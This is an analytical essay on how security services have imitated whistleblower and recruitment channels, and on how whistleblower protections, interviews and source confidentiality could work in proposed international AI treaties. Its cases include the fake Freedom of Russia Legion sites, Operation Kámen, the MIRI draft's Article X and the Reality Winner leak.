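Krebs on Security (2025) reported that visitors found the sites through search engines and that the operators did not seem to advertise them by email. In August 2024 Artem Tamoian, a security researcher who had left Russia in 2019, searched for the Legion on Google and on Yandex, Russia's largest search engine. Google ranked the real site first, while Yandex ranked a fake one first. Tamoian accused Yandex of helping the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. He later found fake sites ranked above the real ones on DuckDuckGo and Bing too, so manipulation of the search results is a more likely explanation than help from Yandex alone.

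Silent Push concluded that the operator was probably Russian intelligence or someone with similar aims. Shared servers and registration details, including the name "Semen Gerda", are good evidence that the same people ran all four sets of sites, but do not show who employed them. The company also cited earlier reports of similar FSB operations and the lack of a financial motive. The last point is fairly persuasive because criminals who copy websites usually want passwords or bank details, whereas these forms asked about politics and military service.

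Russia's Supreme Court declared the Legion a terrorist organisation in March 2023, so Russians caught communicating with it can face 10 to 20 years in prison. Tamoian has no direct evidence that any of the people arrested used the fake sites. The courts classify treason and terrorism cases, so he would be unlikely to find such evidence even if the sites had led to many arrests.

### Why answering is enough

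A security service that screens its officials for disloyalty has to find a few people among many, and those few are trying not to be found. Suppose a ministry employs 10,000 people, 20 of whom would report a treaty violation if they could, and a screening programme correctly flags 90 per cent of those 20 but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The programme would produce 517 suspects, only 18 of whom would report a violation.

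Suppose instead that the service sets up a fake reporting site. Five of the 20 use it, along with two loyal employees who are curious or playing a joke. The service misses 15 of the people it wants, but five of its seven suspects are genuine. It also spends very little, because its suspects came forward on their own.

In many countries, contacting the organisation is itself a crime, so an application or a message can both identify a suspect and serve as evidence at trial. A website's operator can also record the network address of someone who opens the page without filling in the form. A person who believes the channel is safe may also name others who have done nothing to reveal themselves, as happened with Mrs Sterbova's questionnaire.

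A response to a fake channel is weaker evidence of disloyalty when the security service has pressed for it. Jan Prosvic agreed to leave only after three visits and several anonymous calls within ten days, so his presence at the border was weak evidence of his earlier intentions. Someone who responded to an advertisement for well-paid work may have been short of money. A Russian who searched for the Legion by name and filled in the form for combat volunteers showed much clearer intent, although journalists and researchers fill in such forms too.

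A government would learn more from a false treaty channel than from a false recruitment site. If the engineer from the metals plant unknowingly used a false channel to report the locked hall, her own security service would learn her name and what she knew. It could then move the machines before any inspector heard about them.

### People who stay silent

A false channel can serve the state even if it catches nobody, because people who have heard of it may be afraid to use the real one. The StB benefited in this way when its supposed American officer refused people asylum. A false rumour spread from the prisons and labour camps that the Americans were sending refugees back, and it discouraged others from fleeing because they concluded that they had no way out. According to Lukes, Kámen also left Czechoslovak officers unable to tell real Western agents from provocateurs.

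Even a small chance that a channel is fake can be enough to deter someone from reporting. Suppose the engineer would accept a 2 per cent chance of prison to report, and believes that writing to the genuine treaty body carries a 1 per cent chance. If using a fake channel would mean certain arrest, she should keep quiet if she thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the website is fake.

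Blue Message tried to address this fear by acknowledging on its form that visitors "may think this is a trap" and promising that security measures would protect them. However, the operators of a fake channel could have made the same promise. When the campaign asked on X how many people had contacted it, most respondents chose "no one". Hostile readers could vote, so the poll is poor evidence of the real number, but the replies show that the campaign had attracted more mockery than trust.

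The security service has to choose, to some extent, between frightening people and catching them, because fewer people will fill in the forms if everyone hears about the fake sites. The organisation it imitates also faces a difficult choice, since a public warning may save some people and frighten others away. In March 2024 the Freedom of Russia Legion warned its supporters about "fakes" and told them that its website listed its only official Telegram channel. Such a warning is more useful than a general one because it tells readers where to go, if they can find the right website. Honest authorities can cause the same fear by running imitation channels themselves, which is a problem for the sting operations proposed for AI treaties.

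### No documented copy of a treaty body's channel

All these fake channels imitated intelligence services, recruiters, armed groups or a military hotline. There is no publicly documented case of a security service imitating the reporting channel of the IAEA, the OPCW or another treaty body.

One likely reason is that few people look for such a channel, since treaty bodies mostly take accusations from governments. A fake CIA site would attract some of the same people and many others. A prosecutor could also more easily portray a message to the CIA as treason than a letter to an organisation that the country has joined. Or a service may have imitated such a channel without anyone noticing, since the victims would be in prison or would not know how they had been caught.

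A new treaty that invited reports from the public would give more reason to set up fake reporting channels. Building them would be technically easy, because the fake sites that Silent Push found were largely copies of public pages.

### Checking the address

The false sites' addresses often differed from the real ones by a single letter, such as an "h" in place of the "n" in "legion". A treaty body could try to register the misspellings of its own address, but a 13-letter name such as "legionliberty" has 325 variants with one letter changed, and an imitator can use each with many different domain endings. The treaty body can also ask hosting companies to take false sites down, but the operators can put up new ones, as they did in Russia.

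The treaty body can make imitation harder by publishing its correct address in several places that one imitator is unlikely to control. It could print the address in its official documents, post it at its headquarters, and have foreign radio stations read it out. The engineer could then compare the versions, but she would have to make sure that they came from different sources, just as inspectors have to make sure that two reports do not come from the same defector.

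Silent Push found a YouTube channel that had copied the CIA's video on how to contact the agency and put the false CIA site's addresses in the description. Anyone who checked the site against this video would have found that they matched. The site also linked to the CIA's real Telegram account, so checking that link would have reassured them too.

A false address on Tor, a network that hides which sites a person visits, appeared beside the real Telegram link. Software computes the 56-character address of a hidden Tor site from the site's public key, which is paired with a private key that only the site's owner holds. An imitator cannot use the genuine address without that private key, but can generate new key pairs until one produces an address that looks right. The false one began with "ciagov". Each character has 32 possible values, so getting six chosen letters at the start takes about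 a billion attempts (32⁶), which an ordinary computer can manage. Matching all 56 characters is infeasible. The engineer would therefore have to compare the whole address to detect the fake, but most people would probably check only the beginning.

### Making the recipient prove who it is

Malac tested the supposed Americans by listening to their accents and looking at their typewriter. This worked because they were careless and he knew the United States. A source can ask for better proof if the treaty body has published a public key.

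The engineer could make up a random phrase, encrypt it with that key and ask the recipient to tell her what it was. Only someone with the matching private key could read the phrase. A false site might still pass the test by forwarding her encrypted message to the real treaty body and sending her the answer. If she encrypted her whole report with the same key, the false site could not read it, but could still record that someone at her network address had written to the treaty body.

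This test works only if she has the right key. If she copied it from a false website, the imitator would hold the matching private key and pass every test. If a spy steals the treaty body's private key, both the real channel and an imitation will pass.

Someone without the technical skill could ask her contact for a public sign, such as an odd phrase of her choosing in the treaty body's next press release. An impostor would have trouble arranging that. But the treaty body would have to agree to print phrases for strangers before knowing whether their reports were worth anything, and a security service posing as a source could use the same request to learn how the treaty body's staff respond.

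### Meeting in person

A face-to-face meeting removes some doubts about a website, but the victims of Kámen met their supposed rescuers face to face. They saw uniforms, flags and a building, but could not check which side of the border they were on. A meeting is safer if the source chooses the place and the security service could not have built it. The engineer could have some confidence in an official she met inside the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna if she had found her own way there.

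Many of the people with the most to report would struggle to make that journey. Governments often restrict foreign travel by scientists who work on secret weapons, and a request to visit Vienna could itself attract attention. A whistleblower might instead approach an inspector who visits her plant. The government has approved the inspector's visit, so she has less reason to doubt who he is, but its officials accompany him and can see who tries to talk to him.

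Even a perfectly authenticated channel cannot protect someone who is already under surveillance. If a security service has put spying software on the engineer's phone, it can read her report as she types it, before she encrypts it. Blue Message advised Iranians to switch on a virtual private network, which hides the websites a customer visits from the local internet provider. It does not protect her from software on her phone or a camera outside the building where she meets someone. She could reach the real treaty body, receive genuine proof of its identity, and still be arrested as quickly as if she had used a false channel.

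## Whistleblower provisions in the AI treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force lets an insider report a secret AI project to an international body. Researchers have published detailed proposals, including a complete draft treaty, and most of these proposals rely on whistleblowers to reveal what satellites and inspectors would miss. No government has adopted these designs, so their weaknesses are still easy to fix.

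The nearest official arrangement dates from September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither side had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Governments would use the channel to warn each other, and nothing announced so far lets an engineer who knows about a hidden data centre use it.

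### Why the proposals depend on insiders

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A satellite image can show such a building, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a banned model. Harack and colleagues concluded that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing from outside, which limits what they can check without cooperation.

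Some chips may also be in places nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that public information can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. The paper describes hiding a facility with the power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, as difficult but does not rule it out.

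Research needs far fewer chips than training. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, but someone who works with one can report it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted potential whistleblowers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Builders, electricians and suppliers would also know about a hidden data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put its chips on the seabed. Baker and colleagues point out that this might mean hiring one of the few companies that have built an underwater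 data centre, and that every extra contractor adds possible witnesses.

A careful violator would keep the number of witnesses small, choose loyal people and watch them closely. AI is making this easier. Scher expects that by the time any treaty takes effect, AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts. People would probably still build and maintain the data centre, but an electrician may know only that it exists, and so could report an undeclared cluster but not a banned training run.

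Researchers disagree about how effective whistleblower programmes and interviews would be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought both were likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues called their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

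### The protections in Article X

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most complete text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft would require governments to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

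Scher and colleagues observe that nothing in the IAEA's safeguards protects an informant from their own government, and Article X of the draft is meant to provide that protection. Its second paragraph covers anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation to the treaty body or to a member government. It also covers relatives and close associates who help or are at risk. Governments may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison these people, and must offer them asylum and safe travel documents. The treaty body must run confidential channels that people can use anonymously. It may disclose a source's identity only when "strictly necessary and with protective measures in place".

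Suppose a Chinese electrical engineer connects power to a hall in Guizhou province that contains 2,000 AI chips. The hall is missing from the register of clusters that China must update every 90 days, and he decides to report it.

Under Article X, each government must set up a domestic reporting channel that is "interoperable" with the treaty body's. For an engineer in China who knows of a hall of hidden chips, the Chinese channel is a good choice if a private company has hidden them from Beijing as well, because the government has its own reasons to act and can reach the hall within hours. But if the government built the hall, he would be reporting it to the people responsible, and he may not be able to tell whether it did.

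The draft does not define "interoperable". It might mean only that the two systems use the same format, or it might mean that the Chinese system carries messages to the treaty body, in which case its operators could read or block them. If the treaty required a government to run a whistleblower channel, its security service would have less need to set up a false one.

### How the report reaches Beijing

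The engineer could instead write directly to the treaty body. Under the fourth paragraph of Article X, the treaty body gives the United States and China "all information it receives or generates" and "does not filter or withhold" any of it. Each country uses the material in its own verification effort, which draws on its intelligence services. Chinese intelligence officers could therefore officially receive the report that accuses China, including the engineer's name if he gave it. An American who reported a hidden cluster in Nevada would face the same risk from US intelligence.

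Iran had to obtain the IAEA's papers covertly, whereas an accused superpower would receive the treaty body's papers as a matter of course.

Scher and colleagues included the rule because they expect both powers to insist on checking compliance for themselves. Neither is likely to trust an organisation that could keep evidence from it. UNSCOM's staff might have welcomed such a rule in 1998, when the NSA was deciding which Iraqi intercepts to return to them. But UNSCOM and the NSA were both investigating Iraq. Under this rule, one of the two governments receiving the evidence may itself be under investigation.

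The rule would also discourage governments from sharing intelligence. If the United States gave the treaty body satellite pictures of the Guizhou hall, China would get them too. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the treaty body must be able to assure intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal. They also suggest borrowing from the third-party rule when handling sensitive information from interviews and audits. It is hard to see how the treaty body could follow the third-party rule while passing everything it receives to both powers.

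### Reading the two paragraphs together

A lawyer could treat the protection of identities as an exception to the sharing rule, since a specific provision normally prevails over a general one. The treaty body would then pass on the engineer's report without his name. This reading is probably closest to what the drafters wanted, and the examples of shared material in the fourth paragraph, such as declarations and inspection results, do not include informants' identities. But China could reply that removing a name is filtering. Even without the name, Chinese security could work out from a description of the hall's power supply which team of electricians to question.

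China could instead argue that sharing the name is "strictly necessary" because the fourth paragraph requires it. Chinese and American sources would then have almost no protection from their own governments. An engineer in Brazil would be better protected, because the Brazilian government has no automatic right to see the treaty body's files.

The engineer could solve part of the problem by staying anonymous, since the treaty body cannot pass on a name it does not have. But no government can give asylum or travel documents to an unknown person, so he would have to identify himself later to get them.

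A whistleblower could also go to a foreign government. Article X protects people who report to any member state, and only the treaty body has to share everything. Under another article, a government that discovers a banned training run must tell the treaty body but does not have to name its source. This may be the whistleblower's safest route under the draft, but it also looks the most like spying. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, what happens to his report would then depend on that government's interests.

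The simplest fix would be to exempt from the sharing rule anything that could identify a source. Someone at the treaty body would then have to decide which details to remove from each report, and China would have to accept that an organisation it helps to run was withholding some of the evidence against it. Iran complained for years about similar secrecy at the IAEA.

### The accused state's vote

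An inspection of the hall would require consensus on the Executive Council, so China could block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state no such vote. An online version of the AI draft requires only a majority, but a majority of a two-member council is both members, so the difference would matter only if other countries joined.

If China agreed to the inspection, it would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's call, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Foreign officials could watch the site during those 24 hours and search the people and vehicles leaving it. But China would have learned of the suspicion earlier, when the council began discussing it, and the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. If the United States had first raised the matter under the draft's dispute procedure, China would also have had up to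 five days to explain.

China could take the chips away before the searches began. At eight chips to a server, the hall holds 250 servers, which would fit on a small number of lorries. Chips leave no trace comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors can find years later. Inspectors could tell from the power lines and cooling equipment that somebody had run a data centre there, but not which chips it had used or what it had computed.

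The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. China could send false reports about its own harmless sites, vote for inspections it knew would find nothing, and use up the year's allowance. The United States could refuse its consent if it realized the reports were false, but it would then be blocking inspections of suspected Chinese sites.

The consensus rule would also weaken the penalties. China would break the treaty if it arrested the engineer, but the council would presumably need China's vote to establish the violation.

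These vetoes are a less serious flaw because the draft does not rely on the council alone. It also lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, which Scher and colleagues regard as a last resort. Because the treaty body shares everything with members, the United States would have the engineer's report even if China vetoed the inspection.

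That makes a false report more dangerous than it would be in Vienna or The Hague. A third country that wanted to turn the two powers against each other could forge a report about a Chinese cluster, and both would receive it unfiltered. Article XII, which governs these actions, does not require a report to be corroborated before a state acts. The council reviews each action, but a review held after an air strike would do little to help the country that was hit.

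### Routine visits to a guarded office

Encryption cannot protect an informant whom a security service is already watching. Baker and colleagues therefore propose holding the conversation in a building that the inspecting side has secured, perhaps near the company's offices.

A whistleblower who walked to that building alone would reveal himself, so the treaty would require the inspected side to send relevant employees regularly, whether or not they had anything to report. All visits would last equally long, so that the company could not identify a whistleblower by the length of his visit.

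Suppose a company sends 300 employees to the inspectors for 20 minutes each, which takes 100 hours. One of them describes a falsified declaration and the other 299 have nothing to report, but the company sees 300 identical visits. If the inspectors need half an hour to understand the story, everyone has to stay that long, which adds 50 hours. The inspectors cannot call the whistleblower back alone the next day without exposing him, so further questions may have to wait for the next round of visits.

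An employee may not know that anything is wrong until he sees what his employer has told the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the relevant declarations on a computer in the guarded building. A representative of each side would be in the room, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. The company would know that the inspectors were not reading its code, and the employee could check the files without his employer seeing what he looked at. The inspectors could take a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of the files, to check that the company had not shown its employees one declaration and the inspectors another.

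The company might leave out employees who know too much or send impostors in their place. Inspectors could check the visitors against publication records and social media, test whether they know what their jobs require, and consider whether the team is a plausible size. Any impostor could also reveal the deception during the visit.

These checks would work better for AI researchers than for the engineer in Guizhou. He has probably published nothing, and an undeclared hall has no official staff to send. The visits would help him only if he also worked for an organisation known to the inspectors and they counted electricians as relevant employees. Companies such as the chipmaker TSMC have around 100,000 workers, so inspectors could not realistically see everyone. Baker and colleagues suggest that people who are not closely watched could still use Tor or a similar system.

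To discourage false reports, the inspecting side would pay rewards only after independently confirming a report. This rule suits company accounts better than Article X, under which confirming a report about a secret hall might take an inspection that the accused state can veto, so an honest whistleblower could wait indefinitely. Scher and colleagues left payments out of their draft and warned that governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries. In his later paper, Scher favoured strong incentives and cited the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The draft treaty lists no fines among its penalties, so rewards would need another source of money.

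### Questions that employees take home

Companies have reason to fear that inspectors will use private interviews to collect trade secrets. Under the scheme, employees could disclose only a small amount of information and could not hand over models, data or code outside a protected system. The two sides would also agree on what inspectors may ask or tell employees. The company could then learn from its employees whether an inspector had pressed them for secrets.

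Employees who can report improper questions from inspectors can also report the proper ones. Suppose inspectors ask 290 people about their company's declared training runs and ten electricians about a substation in Guizhou. By evening, the company can work out that the inspectors are interested in Guizhou and which employees they expect to know about it. Iran needed a leaked document to learn the IAEA's questions, but a company could compile a list of the inspectors' questions by talking to its staff after work.

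The whistleblower would be in particular danger during those conversations. If he had described the hall and answered questions about it, he would have to leave that out of his account. If the inspectors tried to corroborate his story with his colleagues in the next round, the company would see that the inspectors had become interested in Guizhou soon after his visit.

The inspectors could avoid this by asking everyone the same agreed questions and then inviting them to add anything else. The company would learn little from the questions, but the inspectors could not follow up a lead by questioning only the people likely to know about it. A ban on the company questioning its employees would be hard to enforce once the employees were back in its offices.

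A company worried about improper questions could demand to have someone in the room. The superintelligence draft allows something similar in a separate programme, in which American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers. The researcher's home state could oversee the interviews to guard against misconduct. Its presence might stop a foreign official from bullying a researcher or trying to recruit him as a spy, but it would also stop almost any researcher from accusing their own government.

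Private meetings let researchers make accusations, but they also make it easier to recruit those researchers as spies. An American official who meets hundreds of Chinese researchers one-on-one will soon know which of them are unhappy at work or short of money. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries as interviewers, though these interviewers would still work for that office.

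The records of such a programme would also be valuable to an intelligence service looking for recruits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and their draft would allow officials to track where experienced researchers work.

When a report rests on one person's word, inspectors must also decide how strongly to respond. Baker and colleagues list steps that begin with a request for clarification, followed by a closer investigation of the people or sites in question. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the accused side switch off some or all of its AI clusters while they investigate. A rival might file a false report to cause such a shutdown, since even a few days without its data centres could cost a large AI company a lot of money.

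### Stings and false-flag recruitment

Scher's 2026 paper lists eight ways to detect or prevent secret AI projects, in rough order of priority, starting with whistleblowers and ending with sting operations. In a sting, an investigator might pretend to be hiring for a secret laboratory and see which researchers accept, or ask to rent chips for banned work and see which owners agree. Police already use such methods against drug dealers and people trying to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction. Scher does not endorse every method and warns that some may prove undesirable.

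These stings would target people willing to break the treaty, whereas the StB and the operators of the fake CIA site were looking for people willing to report their governments. A researcher who receives a strange message may still find it hard to tell the difference. If she knows that the authorities pose as secret laboratories, she may wonder whether they also pose as treaty officials. Someone who has worked on a real secret project has even more reason to be afraid, because a supposed whistleblower office might be collecting evidence against him.

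Stings could also encourage reporting, because a researcher who is offered a suspiciously well-paid job has a good reason to report it if the offer may be a test. Real secret projects would find it harder to recruit, since their best candidates might suspect a sting.

But the reporting office would receive many reports of its own stings. Suppose investigators make 50 fake offers in a year, a real secret project makes five, and 60 per cent of the people approached report the offer. The office would receive 30 reports of stings and three of the real project. It could easily tell them apart if it had a list of the stings.

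If the treaty body had such a list and it included an American sting, the superintelligence draft would require the body to tell China, and Chinese officials could warn their researchers. If the treaty body did not know about the sting, a Chinese researcher might report an offer from American agents posing as a secret Chinese laboratory. American analysts could mistake that report for evidence of a real Chinese project unless the two offices in Washington shared information. China would have good reason to regard the sting as espionage.

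A treaty could reduce the damage by forbidding anyone to imitate a reporting channel. It could also guarantee that people who promptly report an offer will not be prosecuted for listening to it, though researchers would have to believe the guarantee for it to work.

Scher regards whistleblowing as minimally invasive and sees little risk of misuse. That is fair compared with some of his other candidates, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, but it is too optimistic about a channel that foreign intelligence services can write to and whose contents go straight to the accused government.

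### Thirty whistleblowers, most of them American

Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) provides the best evidence in this literature on how whistleblowers fare. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and researched each for one and a half to three hours.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13 per cent) are known to have sought anonymity. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, depending on whether the unclear cases are counted. Employers wrongly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and 13 to 23 per cent received death threats. At least 87 per cent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, which is somewhat encouraging for a treaty body that cannot pay whistleblowers.

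Beri and Baker acknowledge that whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so they are less likely to appear on such lists. The lists are therefore poor evidence that whistleblowers seldom want anonymity. Beri and Baker also suspect that stress kept some people from thinking carefully about protecting themselves.

The retaliation figures are a poor guide to what would happen to the engineer in Guizhou. The sample contains only people whose reports got through, and 73 per cent of the cases were in the United States. Most of these people could hire a lawyer, talk to a newspaper or sue. Some made their names public partly to make retaliation easier to see. Publicity would give the engineer much less protection from a government that controls the courts and the press.

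The closest comparisons in the sample are people who disclosed government secrets. Two of the four who sought anonymity, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, leaked classified American documents, were identified, and went to prison. The other two were the source of the Panama Papers, whose identity is still unknown, and Thomas Tamm, whom reporters at The New York Times protected until he told them they did not need to go to jail for him. Four cases are too few to calculate a risk from, and none involved reporting to a treaty body.

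Beri and Baker also considered whether rewards would attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Critics say its team of 30 to 50 is far too small, which would leave each employee with at least 500 tips a year. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to punishment, because companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect to be punished anyway.

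That is a good argument about deterring fraud, where a false tip succeeds only if the regulator believes it, but a report filed as a probe can succeed even if the treaty body dismisses it.

The study recommends letting people report anonymously online or through a lawyer, and offering American visas to foreign whistleblowers. A lawyer can pass on questions and answers without revealing the client's name, so the engineer would not have to choose between staying silent and sending a second risky message. But he would first have to find a lawyer in China who was willing to accuse the government on his behalf and whom the police were not already watching.

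## How a treaty body can check a report without revealing it

A lawyer can keep a whistleblower's name from a treaty body, but the body still has to check whether the report is true, usually by asking someone else. Asking can expose the source. In 2017, an American news website asked the US government about a document from an anonymous source, and the FBI went to the source's home four days later.

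### How a request to verify a document led to Reality Winner

Reality Winner worked for a contractor at a government intelligence site in Georgia. In May 2017 she anonymously mailed the news website The Intercept a top-secret NSA report on Russian attempts to hack into American voting systems. The editors wanted to be sure the report was genuine before they wrote about it.

FBI agent Garrick (2017) swore in *Application for a Search Warrant* that on 24 May a reporter had texted photographs of the pages to an acquaintance who worked for a government contractor. The reporter mentioned that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, Georgia, which revealed the city where the source lived. The acquaintance wrongly thought the pages were fake. On 30 May The Intercept itself gave the NSA a copy. The acquaintance told the NSA about the text messages on 1 June, the same day the NSA notified the FBI.

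As Garrick (2017) explained in *Criminal Complaint*, NSA staff noticed creases in the copy, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Their records showed that six people had printed it since it came out on 5 May. Staff examined the six people's desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept. When Garrick spoke to her at home on 3 June, she admitted printing and mailing the report. The Intercept published its story two days later, not knowing about her arrest. A court sentenced her to 63 months in prison (The Intercept, 2018).

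Winner's emails were unrelated to the leak. She had written from a private account at the end of March, more than a month before the NSA report came out, apparently to ask for podcast transcripts. The emails mattered only because none of the other five had sent any. A visit to the IAEA's website last year could single out the engineer at the metals plant in the same way.

In *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017), The Intercept admitted that its practices "fell short" of its own standards. Its editor-in-chief also maintained that asking the institutions concerned to verify a document carries some unavoidable risks. According to Fortune (2017), the records on Winner's work computer gave her away far more than the nearly invisible dots that some printers add to each page. The NSA could have searched the same records after reading the published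 story, so a more careful check might only have delayed her arrest.

A treaty body can be more cautious than a news outlet because it does not have to publish what it receives. It can also avoid showing a document to the organisation that keeps the records of who printed it. Often it can check the events a document describes instead of the document itself. The Intercept's reporters might have looked for traces of the hacking among local election officials and learned whether the attacks had happened. They would not have learned whether the NSA knew about the attacks, which was part of the story. Inspectors who want to know what is in a locked hall have less need to prove that a letter about it is genuine.

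### Dividing the work among three offices

A treaty body can limit how much any one staff member learns. When the engineer writes about the locked hall, a receiving office stores her name and writes a summary. Analysts compare the summary with declarations, trade records and satellite images, but never see her letter. If they recommend a visit, the inspectors get a list of buildings to enter but aren't told why. A spy among the inspectors could reveal where they were going, and a spy among the analysts could reveal the allegation, but only someone in the receiving office could reveal her name.

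Mentioning March in the summary would narrow the possible sources to the nine people who were on shift when the machines arrived. Giving only the year protects the whistleblower better, but the analysts then cannot look for a matching delivery in that month's customs records.

It is hard to know which details to remove from an anonymous report. The Intercept (2020) later explained that verifying the NSA document was "fraught with risk" because its staff did not know who the source was. If they had known she lived in Augusta, they would have had an obvious reason not to disclose the postmark. A receiving office that can reach the engineer safely should ask her how many people know each fact in her letter.

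A treaty body should store informants' names separately from their reports. When the FBI searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson during an investigation of a government contractor, it took her phone, two laptops and a voice recorder. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out that the material could identify sources unconnected to that investigation. A thief who stole an inspector's laptop could also expose several informants if their names were on it.

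A treaty body also needs a log of who opens each file. The NSA's log worked well after the leak, but its access controls had not prevented the leak. Winner's clearance let her search for and print a report unrelated to her job, although the rules limited her to what she needed for her work. A system that enforced that rule would have blocked the search. The log needs protection too, because a spy could use it to learn which reports the analysts keep reopening.

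The IAEA and the OPCW both have written duties of confidentiality. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) restates the IAEA's duty in its regulations as an obligation to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention places a similar duty on the OPCW for information about "civil and military activities and facilities". The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers general principles for handling information, the employment and conduct of staff, the protection of sensitive installations during inspections, and breaches of confidentiality.

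Negotiators wrote these confidentiality duties mainly to protect states and companies that must admit inspectors. An informant's name could count as "other confidential information" at the IAEA, but it fits less easily into the OPCW's wording about activities and facilities. A treaty that invites reports from individuals should explicitly include their identities in the information it protects.

### What the analysts and inspectors lose

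An analyst who knows nothing about the engineer cannot tell whether she has been inside the hall or only heard about it from colleagues, or whether she has a grudge over a lost promotion. The receiving office can help by grading its sources, for example by telling the analysts that this one saw the machines herself and has not reported before. The analysts then depend on one officer's opinion, and a false defector who wins that officer's trust has in effect deceived them all. A second officer could review the grades, but would also have to know the sources' names.

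The analysts may also count one source twice. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the hall contains undeclared machines, and that such a report is four times as likely if the machines exist as if they do not. One report should raise their estimate to about 31 per cent, and a second, independent report should raise it to 64 per cent. But if both summaries come from the same engineer, who wrote to the treaty body and also talked to a foreign government, the estimate should stay at about 31 per cent.

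The receiving office could prevent this by telling analysts only that two particular reports are not independent. Giving each source a number would also work, but it is less safe, because anyone who collected all the summaries from source 17 could work out where that person had been and when. Either method works only if the office knows the name of the source behind each report, and under the third-party rule a government that passes on intelligence will often withhold its source's name.

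Inspectors who do not know why they are visiting a plant cannot reveal the reason, but they may overlook evidence such as bolt holes in the floor where machines used to stand. Amorim's panel wanted to keep every stage of an inspection confidential, but recommended that, within that limit, inspectors should learn the broader aims of the work and see the reports of missions to which they had contributed. One compromise is to brief the team leader fully and have the rest of the team examine every building with equal care. This takes longer, and the leader must still avoid revealing which building matters by hurrying towards it.

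### Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemmas

*Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, offers a theory of how governments decide whether to trust this system with their own intelligence.

They describe a "disclosure dilemma", which arises when a government would gain by exposing another state's violation but would also suffer because others would adapt to what they learned. For example, when Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, it alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy the graves. A government does not face this dilemma if its evidence incriminates an ally, because it will keep quiet, or if nobody can exploit the evidence, because it can publish.

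Removing the sensitive details does not solve the problem. Carnegie and Carson argue in a draft of the theory chapter for *Secrets in Global Governance* that inspectors need those details to check the claim, and that other governments have good reason to distrust a bare conclusion from an interested party. Showing the evidence only to friendly governments is not enough either, because the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

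Carnegie and Carson propose that governments share the details with an international organisation that can keep them secret. A few vetted officials test the details against other evidence and publish only their conclusions. The organisation needs a reputation for neutrality as well as good security. Carnegie and Carson point to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had struggled to get American intelligence. After it adopted procedures to protect confidential material, the United States provided information that helped it indict Slobodan Milošević.

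Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on the IAEA, using new data on the intelligence that governments had given it and a survey of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) and the book chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), they conclude that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

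The first result is easier to accept than the second. Governments have an obvious reason to share more with an organisation that keeps secrets, and researchers would probably undercount secret sharing, so the real increase may have been larger. But Carnegie and Carson themselves argue that the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible. It could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence, and some of them less interested in nuclear weapons, even without the reforms.

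Most of the practitioners interviewed considered these organisations' secrecy protections reliable. Their confidence deserves some caution, because a theft can stay hidden for years, as Iran's reading of confidential IAEA papers did.

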